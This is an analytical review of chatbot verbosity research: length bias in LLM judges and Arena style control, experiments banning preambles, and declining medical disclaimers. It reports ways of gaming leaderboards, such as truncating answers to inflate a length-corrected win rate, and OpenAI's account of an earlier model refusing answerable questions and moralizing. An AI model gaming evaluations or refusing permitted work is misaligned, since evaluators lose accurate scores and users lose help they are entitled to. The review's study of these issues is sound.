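The function σ is the one reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability.

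| Term | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | θₘ − θᵦ | How good the tested model is compared with the reference |
| Length | φ × tanh((Lₘ − Lᵦ) / s) | The effect of the difference in length |
| Instruction | (ψₘ − ψᵦ) × γ | How the comparison changes with the difficulty of the instruction |

Lₘ and Lᵦ are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. If φ is 0.8, an answer longer by one standard deviation gains 0.61, and one longer by two gains only 0.77. The difficulty of each instruction, γ, comes from an earlier regression on all the models together. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

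The second step sets the length term to zero and recalculates the probability for each instruction. The average is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model's answers are slightly worse than the reference's but usually longer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the terms are the same for every instruction, with −0.2 for quality (the model and instruction terms together) and +0.6 for length:

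- Raw win rate: σ(−0.2 + 0.6) = σ(0.4) = 60%
- Corrected win rate: σ(−0.2) = 45%

The model appears to beat the reference until the correction removes the advantage of its longer answers.

On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the reference. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

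The correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, with almost no effect on entries that had not been manipulated.

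### Agreement with human votes

Dubois and colleagues checked the correction against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is fairly good evidence for the correction, though with so few models the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

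The Arena scores weren't corrected for length at the time. The higher correlation therefore suggests that length had distorted the judge's ranking more than the human one, but it doesn't show that people were free of length bias. A correlation between rankings also can't show whether the corrected win rates are the right size.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena began to correct the human votes too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which they call style control. The site already used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into a score for each model. Style control adds four features to the same regression: differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the feature is based on:

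(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates a score for each model and one coefficient for each feature, shared across all models. The scores then rank the models with style held equal.

Length had a far larger effect than formatting. Controlling for both moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

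Developers tailor models to these votes. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it submitted was customised for human preference.

The site, now called Arena, still uses this approach in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* describes Bradley-Terry ratings with extra features to control for style. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without this correction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking switched to uncorrected scores by default in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. This implies corrected scores were the default for ordinary chat.

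Arena has since added other corrections. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. People in these chats favoured the answer on the left and answers from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies, so the regression now includes a term for each bias. A separate ranking of AI agents, launched in June, also uses signs of success or failure such as file downloads and retries.

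Small corrections can matter because the leading models' scores are close. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in creative writing. On the usual Elo scale, a four-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes. Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that style control can't separate length from everything that comes with it. On a reasoning question, for example, a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. The regression could then attribute some of the explanation's value to length.

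### Longer answers may contain more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this is the main reason longer answers win. They divide an answer's quality into two parts:

- Desirability is the probability that an evaluator will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and not on length.
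- Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how much the answer contains that the question doesn't already determine.

To test the split, they had GPT-4 judge its usual answers against altered ones. Answers repeated three times were much longer but contained no new information, and they won less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for comprehensive answers raised the win rate to 66%, while asking for brief ones lowered it to 16%.

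These results are good evidence that the judge doesn't simply count words. But an answer can gain information mass without getting better. The sentence about protein in the egg reply adds information, but so would a false claim about cholesterol. Hu and colleagues also don't measure desirability separately, so they can attribute a long answer's win to its information mass and its loss to low desirability, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

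They also asked 25 technology workers who know language models well to compare the same kinds of answers. In the last column of the table below, the reference answer was about as long as GPT-4's.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
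| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The human raters strongly preferred the longer answers. The judge's raw win rates were within about five points of the human rates, while the length-controlled rates were 7 to 24 points away. The raw rates were also closer to the human rates for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B under all three instructions. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable.

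That comparison is a little unfair, because length control is meant to predict preferences between answers of equal length. The last column is a better standard, and against it the length-controlled rates for GPT-4 are off by only 2 to 10 points. But length control still overestimates the win rates of concise answers from the other two models by 18 and 22 points.

Training on the choices of people who prefer longer answers would encourage chatbots to write longer answers, whether those people were biased or had good reasons. The difference therefore matters less for explaining why chatbots write so much.

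### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead of correcting the score afterwards. Their version of the test, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each instruction, all written by GPT-4, with one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference in the same length band. In the human study of GPT-4's answers, the judge's win rates on these matched pairs were within about one point of those from human judges.

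Matching also avoids a weakness of the regression. If a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the reference's, the length term barely changes between instructions, so the regression has little basis for separating length from quality. This may explain why GPT-4's length-controlled win rate fell from 54% to 36% when its average answer grew from 708 words to 913, while its raw win rate fell only from 71% to 67%.

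Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to check whether preference training does more than lengthen answers. DPO lengthened the average answer of Tülu 2 70B, an open chat model, from 184 to 267 words. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the improvement remained when its answers were compared with reference answers of similar length. But the two tests use different reference answers, so the 1.3-point difference isn't an exact measure of how much length contributed.

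AdapAlpaca's length bands are too wide for short questions. References in the shortest band average 146 words, so a two-word answer such as "ten minutes" could be compared with one about 70 times as long. AdapAlpaca also doesn't penalise padding, because a model that adds 300 surplus words is compared with a longer reference. Length control doesn't penalise it either, because it only tries to cancel the effect of length on the judge. A model can therefore score well on both tests and still be verbose by YapBench's standard.

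### Separating bias from merit

Researchers could separate the two by adding different kinds of text to the same short answer and asking people which version they prefer. They would choose the additions at random and keep the rest of the answer unchanged. For the egg question, the predictions would be:

| Text added to "Ten minutes in boiling water" | If people reward length | If people reward useful information |
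|---|---|---|
| The same advice in other words | Longer answer wins | No advantage |
| A fact about protein | Longer answer wins | No advantage |
| Advice to cool the egg in iced water | Longer answer wins | Longer answer wins |
| A false claim about food safety | Longer answer wins | Longer answer loses, if people notice |

The experiment should also include an LLM judge, because its biases may differ from people's. *PRIMEAPE* provides some evidence of this, since the judge usually chose the longer answer when people had called a tie. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

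Votes alone can't show whether a preference for longer answers is bias, because people may reward an answer for looking thorough without checking it. A stronger test would randomly assign people the short or long answer, then measure whether they could complete the task and how long it took. The preference would look like bias if people voted for the longer answers but did no better with them. If the longer answers helped them avoid mistakes or follow-up questions, a length correction would remove real merit from the scores. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting, which could provide some of this evidence if the trials measured more than votes.

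## What happens when a chatbot may not open with a preamble

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing a chatbot from opening with phrases like "Certainly!" and "Great question!" can damage the rest of its answer. When they told two small chat models not to use such openings, the answers became much shorter and an LLM judge rated them less thorough.

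### Small restrictions on wording

The researchers wrote 40 prompts, divided equally among explanations, advice, comparisons and technical questions. Examples include "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" and "How can I improve my public speaking skills?" Unlike YapBench's questions, these call for several paragraphs.

They then added one small restriction to each prompt. Six were single bans, on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or five linking words such as "however". Two more combined the comma ban with a ban on either colons or lists. None mentioned length. They gave an LLM judge the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, in random order, and it rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness and usefulness.

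GPT-4o rated the answers of all seven chat models tested as less comprehensive under these bans, from 17% lower for Mistral 7B to 48% lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Ten people with scientific or technical training also compared 960 pairs of answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers were restricted. Their comprehensiveness ratings fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen.

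A smaller experiment tested four instructions that a company might give its chatbot. It covered only Llama and Qwen, and GPT-4o was the only judge.

| Instruction | Change in comprehensiveness, Llama 3.1 8B | Change in comprehensiveness, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Don't open with a preamble | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedge claims | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

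The no-preamble instruction listed five phrases to avoid: "Certainly!", "Great question!", "I'd be happy to help!", "Sure!" and "Of course!" It ended, "Start directly with the first substantive sentence of your answer." With this instruction, Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. The judge preferred the unrestricted answer for all 40 prompts with Qwen and 92% of the time with Llama.

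The hedging instruction told the models to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may" and "might". Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models' factual knowledge has become tied to assertive phrasing. But the judge could also have marked an explanation down for hedging facts that are not in doubt. This condition measures the effect of hedging on request, so it can't show why models hedge when nobody asks them to.

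### Praise, restatement and moral warnings

Preambles can serve different purposes, and the experiment covers only some of them. Praise and acknowledgements such as "Great question!" and "Certainly!" are mainly for politeness, and all five banned phrases are of this kind.

A restatement such as "Raw eggs in the fridge" can help the user notice a misunderstanding. The instruction to start with the first substantive sentence may discourage restatements too, although it doesn't name them.

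In a moral warning, the model comments on the request itself, for example by calling an activity unethical before explaining it. The 40 prompts were about ordinary subjects such as photosynthesis and time management, where a model has little reason to moralise, so the results provide little evidence about the moralising preambles that OpenAI set out to remove from ChatGPT.

### The opening as the start of a template

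Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues write that the preamble "is not filler". In their view, post-training teaches a model a small set of templates for full, structured answers, and the opening phrase starts one of them. If the model can't write that phrase, it falls back on a short answer. On this reading, "Certainly!" helps the model write what follows, even if no reader wants it.

They support this with four further findings, all from the word and punctuation bans:

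- **Rewriting restored most of the length.** With a ban on commas or "the", answers written directly kept 49% of their usual length for Llama, 13% for Qwen and 52% for Mistral. When the models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, they kept 96%, 59% and 91%.
- **Length was predictable before the first word.** The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict an answer's length from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Across five chat models, it explained 51% to 94% of the variation.
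- **Many facts disappeared.** GPT-4o listed the factual claims in unrestricted answers to eight prompts and looked for them in the restricted ones. It found 49.8% of them.
- **Base models showed small, mixed effects on average.** Under the same bans, comprehensiveness fell by 8% for the Llama base model and 11% for Mistral's, and rose by 7% for Qwen's.

The rewriting result is good evidence that the models could write longer answers under the bans. However, none of the four findings directly tests the preamble. The researchers ran the no-preamble test only on the two chat models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the effect. They also call the preamble "RLHF-trained" without comparing training stages, although models can also learn greetings from SFT alone.

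### A request for a shorter answer?

A simpler explanation is that the models treated the instruction as a request for brevity. The instruction sets no limit on length or detail, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out, but someone who tells a chatbot to skip the pleasantries may well want a short answer. Chat models learn from examples of how people phrase requests, so they could have learned to associate this kind of instruction with short answers.

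The unrestricted answers printed in the paper also fit the template explanation poorly. Llama's answer about gradient descent opens with a bold title, and Qwen's answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system". Neither contains a preamble. The paper doesn't report how often the models normally used one. If Qwen rarely began with "Certainly!", banning that word can't explain why its answers lost three quarters of their length.

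The semicolon ban is similarly hard to explain. Most chatbot answers need few semicolons, so banning them should barely affect a template. Yet in the sample used to count claims, the ban cut Llama's answers to 54% of their length and Qwen's to 31%. Perhaps any unusual rule about style makes these models write short, plain answers.

The rewriting experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because only the rewriting prompt, not the direct one, included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive. If the models treated the ban as a request for brevity, that instruction could have cancelled that effect.

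The probe is also weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. The researchers trained it on a mixture of 40 unrestricted prompts and 80 restricted ones, so it could predict length fairly well just by detecting whether a restriction was present. Suppose unrestricted answers average 400 words and restricted ones 60, with a standard deviation of 60 within each group. The variance between the groups is (1/3) × (2/3) × 340², or about 25,700, and the variance within them is 60², or 3,600. A probe that detected only the restriction would explain this share of the variation:

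R² = 25,700 / (25,700 + 3,600) = 0.88

A larger drop in length would raise R² further. This may be why the probe worked best on the models whose answers deteriorated most, a pattern the researchers take as support for their theory. It could also explain why the probe failed on base models, if the restrictions had no consistent effect on the length of their answers.

Answer length is also partly predictable in ordinary use. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts without these restrictions. On natural-language questions, the probes' average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the typical length. A model can therefore carry information about the length of its answer even when no template has failed.

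The base-model comparison is also limited because base models often don't follow instructions, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report how often models obeyed the bans for only two models, both chat models. If a base model ignored the comma ban, we would not expect its answer to get worse. Some bans also had larger effects than the averages suggest, in both directions. For the Llama base model, banning "the" lowered ratings by 23%, while banning commas and lists together raised them by 17%.

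### Whether the shorter answers were worse

The judge's instructions favoured long answers, describing the lowest ratings as "very brief or shallow" and the higher ones as thorough, with examples and structure. A 113-word answer would probably score poorly by this standard even if it contained everything the user wanted to know. Ratings for usefulness moved almost exactly with those for comprehensiveness. The researchers see this as confirmation that the lost detail mattered, but it could also mean that the judge didn't distinguish between the two.

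Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reply that human evaluators noticed the loss too. The evaluators scored four aspects of information, including correctness and helpfulness, and two of style, conciseness and readability. Information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as style scores. The researchers argue that a mere preference for length would have affected both equally.

I don't find this argument convincing, because a preference for long answers would show most in ratings of depth and detail. The conciseness scale was also unusual because its instructions defined a short answer with little content as "empty, not concise". The evaluators rated the restricted answers as less concise than the much longer originals. They also rated Qwen's restricted answers 22% lower for correctness. Those answers may have contained more errors, but a poor overall impression could also have lowered every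 score.

The count of surviving claims is less dependent on taste, but it needs a comparison that the paper doesn't include. A chatbot asked the same question twice will often choose different facts, even without a restriction. The ban on lists gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it shortened answers much less:

| Model | Ban | Length kept | Original claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
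| Llama 3.1 8B | Lists | 92.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commas | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Lists | 105.5% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Commas | 39.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lists | 69.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Commas | 10.5% | 33.9% |

When Mistral could not use lists, its answers were slightly longer than the originals but kept only 59% of their claims, so shortening can't explain the missing claims. For Llama, the comma ban cut the length almost in half, yet the share of claims kept was only four percentage points lower than under the list ban.

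The shorter answers probably did lose some content, since they had less room for new claims, which the count ignores. Qwen's answers under the comma ban lost about two thirds of the original claims, which is hard to explain as normal variation. But the overall figure of 49.8% exaggerates how much information the restrictions removed.

### Grading answers alone or in pairs

The size of the loss also depends on whether the judge sees one answer or two. When GPT-4o mini graded Llama's answers individually, the eight bans lowered their scores by an average of 3.5%. When it compared restricted and unrestricted answers in pairs, the fall was 23.4%. The list ban led to no measured loss in individual grading, but a 12.9% loss in paired comparison.

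Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that grading answers one at a time misses serious damage, because a judge that sees only a short, accurate answer has no evidence of what is missing. Their conclusion is plausible and gives developers a good reason to compare answers directly when they change a system prompt.

The two tests also used different criteria. In the individual test, the judge had to consider clarity and ignore formatting. In the paired test, the judge had to consider comprehensiveness and usefulness, be "discriminating" and use the full scale. These differences could explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would use the same criteria for both tests.

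Paired grading isn't necessarily closer to a user's experience either, because most users see only one answer. They may not notice that a helpful fact is missing, but they also won't mark down an adequate answer because a longer one exists.

### Can an opening word determine the length?

Experiments that change the opening itself provide stronger evidence for the general idea of a trigger. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first few tokens of an answer and let a base model continue. Olmo-3-7B normally solved 42% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When its answers began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", it solved 78%, and the average answer grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700.

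In part of the model's training data, 83% of the artificial worked solutions began with "Okay". To test whether this association mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture and retrained the model from an earlier stage. When its answers opened with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mixture. An opening word can therefore lead a model to produce a type of answer because of what followed that word in training, regardless of its meaning. Since this happened in a base model, the effect doesn't require preference training.

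In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took model reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that word with "First" or "To", kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. On school mathematics, changing the word to "First" cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's remaining reasoning from 1,019 tokens to 347, while accuracy hardly changed (94.8% and 94.5%).

Longer reasoning was more useful on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues replaced "First" or "To" with "Okay" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning and kept the next 49 tokens, accuracy on competition problems rose from 58.6% to 78.1%. The rest of the reasoning grew from 337 to 2,272 tokens.

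These experiments make it plausible that opening with "Certainly!" could lead a model to write a longer answer than it otherwise would. But they all tested reasoning on problems with checkable answers. They don't show that a polite opening improves an explanation of photosynthesis, or that the no-preamble instruction shortened answers by removing an opening that triggers longer ones.

### Larger and newer models

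To address doubts about model size, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Comprehensiveness fell by 35% and 31% under the word and punctuation bans, more than it did for the smaller Llama model. They didn't test the no-preamble instruction on either model.

In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked words in software, which avoided the problem of how a model interprets an instruction. At the start of most words, their program removed the model's most probable token, so the model had to continue with its second choice. The table shows how many school mathematics problems each model could still solve, out of those it had solved before.

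| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |

Most chat models coped much better than their base versions, and a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model still solved 93%. Answers became about 1.4 times as long, whereas the instructions in *One Token Away from Collapse* made them shorter. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training leaves a model dependent on its usual words. However, Kamijo and colleagues measured accuracy, not thoroughness, and their program could miss the first token, so they didn't test the preamble itself.

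Instructions that ban words don't always make answers worse. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to avoid 20 filler words such as "really" and "certainly". Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 83.0% to 89.7% among answers that obeyed the ban, though GPT-4o mini didn't improve. A correct answer to these questions can be short, so the answers could have lost detail without being marked wrong.

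Evidence on formatting instructions suggests that some newer models handle restrictions better. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking for a data format such as JSON lowered accuracy in most open models tested but had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.1 Fast. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 still lost 5.3 percentage points on a difficult mathematics competition, so the effect may reappear when the task is hard enough. Neither study repeated the no-preamble test, so its result still depends on two small models from 2024.

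### A cleaner test

A better experiment would start with prompts to which the model normally responds with a preamble. It would then separate the loss of the phrase from the instruction to avoid it:

| Change | If the phrase starts a full answer | If the instruction suggests brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the phrase but ask for the usual amount of detail | Shorter answer | Usual length |
| Block the phrase in software, with no instruction | Shorter answer | Usual length |
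| Keep the instruction but supply "Certainly!" as the first word | Usual length | Shorter answer |

Banning an irrelevant word, such as "xylophone", would show whether any rule about wording shortens answers. The test should also include recent models and count the claims in two unrestricted answers to the same prompt, to measure how much the claims normally vary.

Researchers could also test whether the preamble has any value for readers. They could delete it from finished answers and ask people to compare the two versions without telling them the purpose of the test. The rest of the text would be identical, so neither brevity nor a missing trigger could affect the result. If people preferred the version with "Great question!", evaluators could be teaching models to write it. If they had no preference, developers could let a model write the phrase, in case it helps with the rest of the answer,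 and remove it before the user sees it.

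## Medical disclaimers and ChatGPT's caveats, 2022 to 2026

Newer chatbots seldom tell users that they aren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave the same medical questions and images to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 model's answers to the questions, but in 0.97% of the 2025 models' answers. For images, the rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

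In March 2026, OpenAI advertised the removal of caveats as an improvement to ChatGPT. Both changes help test the safety-tuning explanation, which predicts that warnings will appear and disappear as company policy changes.

### What counted as a disclaimer

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 questions that people type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. A physician reviewed the questions. The researchers also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, each with a simple prompt such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

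Seventeen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek answered the questions, and models from all of these companies except DeepSeek interpreted the images. The researchers ran every prompt three times between February and April 2025, so the years in their results refer to when the models were released rather than when they were tested.

The researchers counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model was not a licensed medical professional and that its answer could not replace professional advice. They used text patterns and manual review to find phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They excluded advice to see a doctor because it doesn't mention the model's own limits, so an answer that ended "Go to the emergency department now" would count as having no disclaimer.

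### An uneven decline

| Year of release | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (16.5%), GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%), Grok Beta (6%) | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%), Claude 3 Opus (7.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5%) | 7.5% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%), GPT-4.5 (0%), Grok 3 (0%) | 0.97% |

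Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the four averages and estimated that they fell by 8.1 percentage points a year. The line makes the decline look steadier than it was. The first average comes from a single model, and about three fifths of that model's disclaimers came in answers about mental health. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of those answers and in 12.7% of the rest.

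The 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Assuming it weights every model equally, as the 2023 and 2025 averages do, the other eight models averaged only about 1.3%. Most new models had therefore almost stopped giving these disclaimers a year before the end of the period. OpenAI's models provide the clearest evidence of a decline, since a change in the mix of companies can't explain a drop within one company. Their rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5%, 14.7% and then zero for GPT-4.5.

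The figure of 1.05% for images doesn't match the study's own results. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin images, in 3.1% of answers. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average across the four models is about 10%, so the rate for images roughly halved between 2023 and 2025, and it came close to zero only for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

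Disclaimers could also disappear between versions of one model, even though a user would have seen the same model name throughout. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version.

### Advice to see a doctor is still common

A chatbot can stop mentioning its own limits and still refer people to a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) counts both kinds of statement. In July 2025, the study put 227 questions that patients had sent to online medical services to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

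GPT-4o graded each answer by the strongest warning it contained, on this scale:

1. No disclaimer or referral
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. Advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse
4. Advice to see a doctor
5. Advice to see a doctor urgently

Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a medical professional. Two doctors also graded 240 of the answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was moderate to substantial.

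Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, yet 89% of its answers in Reis's study were in the top two grades. These results are compatible because the studies counted different things. The questions also differed. Reis kept only those from people with undiagnosed symptoms who wanted guidance, whereas someone who asks whether two drugs interact may not need to see a doctor.

All four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases, so a referral is more informative than "I am an AI", which is true of every answer.

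The strength of the advice had almost no relationship with length (r = −0.04), although Grok 3 averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4 only 215. This is consistent with Han's finding that a Korean model lost its investment warnings when it learned to be brief, because that model's answers shrank to two sentences, while 215 words are more than enough to include a referral. Most answers were also in the top two grades, which left little variation for length to explain.

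Other studies have found very different rates, even for the same models. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested chatbots on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* asked ten chatbots 25 text questions and five image questions about low back pain.

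| Test | Chatbot | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Sharma and colleagues) | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0% |
| Children's hip X-rays | GPT-4o | 96.9% |
| Back pain, text | ChatGPT 5 | 100% |
| Back pain, images | ChatGPT 5 | 0% |

The zero for ChatGPT 5 comes from only five answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the same split, with a disclaimer in every text answer and in none of its five answers about images. Both models are newer than any that Sharma and colleagues tested, so disclaimers have not disappeared entirely from recent chatbots.

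The wording of the prompt probably explains part of the variation. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested GPT-4o with questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. The share of answers with a disclaimer or a reminder to consult a professional ranged from 1.3% to about 70%, depending on the style of prompt. A difference that large could easily hide a change between two generations of models, or be mistaken for one.

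### Should every medical answer carry a warning?

Sharma and colleagues want medical disclaimers to be a "non-optional safety feature" that adapts to the seriousness of the case. They argue that people can mistake fluent, confident answers for expert guidance, and may then delay treatment or treat themselves wrongly. They think even an accurate model needs a warning because it can't replace a professional. They also observe that no consistent, enforceable regulation requires such disclaimers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

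The main objection is that a warning in every answer can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Warnings that appear in only some answers may not help either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases of acute eye problems. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often a case led to potentially harmful answers and how often the answers had a disclaimer, but ten cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

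Warnings can also look arbitrary. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers asked four chatbots to recommend homeopathic remedies. Refusals and disclaimers clustered by date and by chatbot, so the researchers concluded that changes to the chatbots had more to do with them than the health complaints did. They doubt that inconsistent warnings improve trust or health.

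It is still unclear whether disclaimers change what people do. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis cites earlier work suggesting that disclaimers alone barely affect users, but also a study in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Disclaimers might therefore help by making people more careful in general, even if they don't identify which answers are wrong.

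Warnings are easiest to justify when they are specific. From "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", a user learns what to watch for and what to do, neither of which is clear from "I am not a doctor". Sharma and colleagues demand that disclaimers adapt to the case, which partly meets this objection, but their study didn't count referrals, which often adapt to the case already.

### What GPT-5.3 Instant removed

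ChatGPT's caveats also annoyed people. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new version of ChatGPT's most used model, OpenAI acknowledged complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overly cautious or preachy and sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. OpenAI said the new model would refuse less often and tone down "moralizing preambles". Hall writes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* that ChatGPT's formulaic replies had by then become a source of memes.

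OpenAI illustrated the change with a request for help calculating trajectories for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant began with about 65 words on what it would and would not do. It offered to explain the physics but declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. It then listed safe alternatives, such as calculations with fictional numbers, before giving the standard formulas. It ended by asking whether the user wanted help with a game, a story, physics or real archery.

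GPT-5.3 Instant's answer began "Yes — I can help with that", followed by a request for the arrow's weight, the bow's strength and the distance to the target. In its worked example, an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second would travel about 845 metres without air resistance. The answer included the caveat that real arrows usually reach only 200 to 350 metres.

OpenAI presents this as the removal of a long preamble, but the new model also offered help that the old one had refused. GPT-5.2 would not do calculations aimed at a real target, whereas GPT-5.3 asked for the target distance and offered to work out the launch angle. The old 65-word opening described a restriction on the rest of the answer, so deleting only the opening would have left the restriction in place and made it harder for the user to understand.

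Another of OpenAI's examples involves something closer to pure preamble. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 opens by assuring them that they are "not broken". GPT-5.3 drops that line, though it still tells the user that the problem usually isn't a personal failure. Its answer is longer, with nine numbered points instead of six. In this case, at least, the model that skipped the preamble didn't become brief, unlike the two small models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested.

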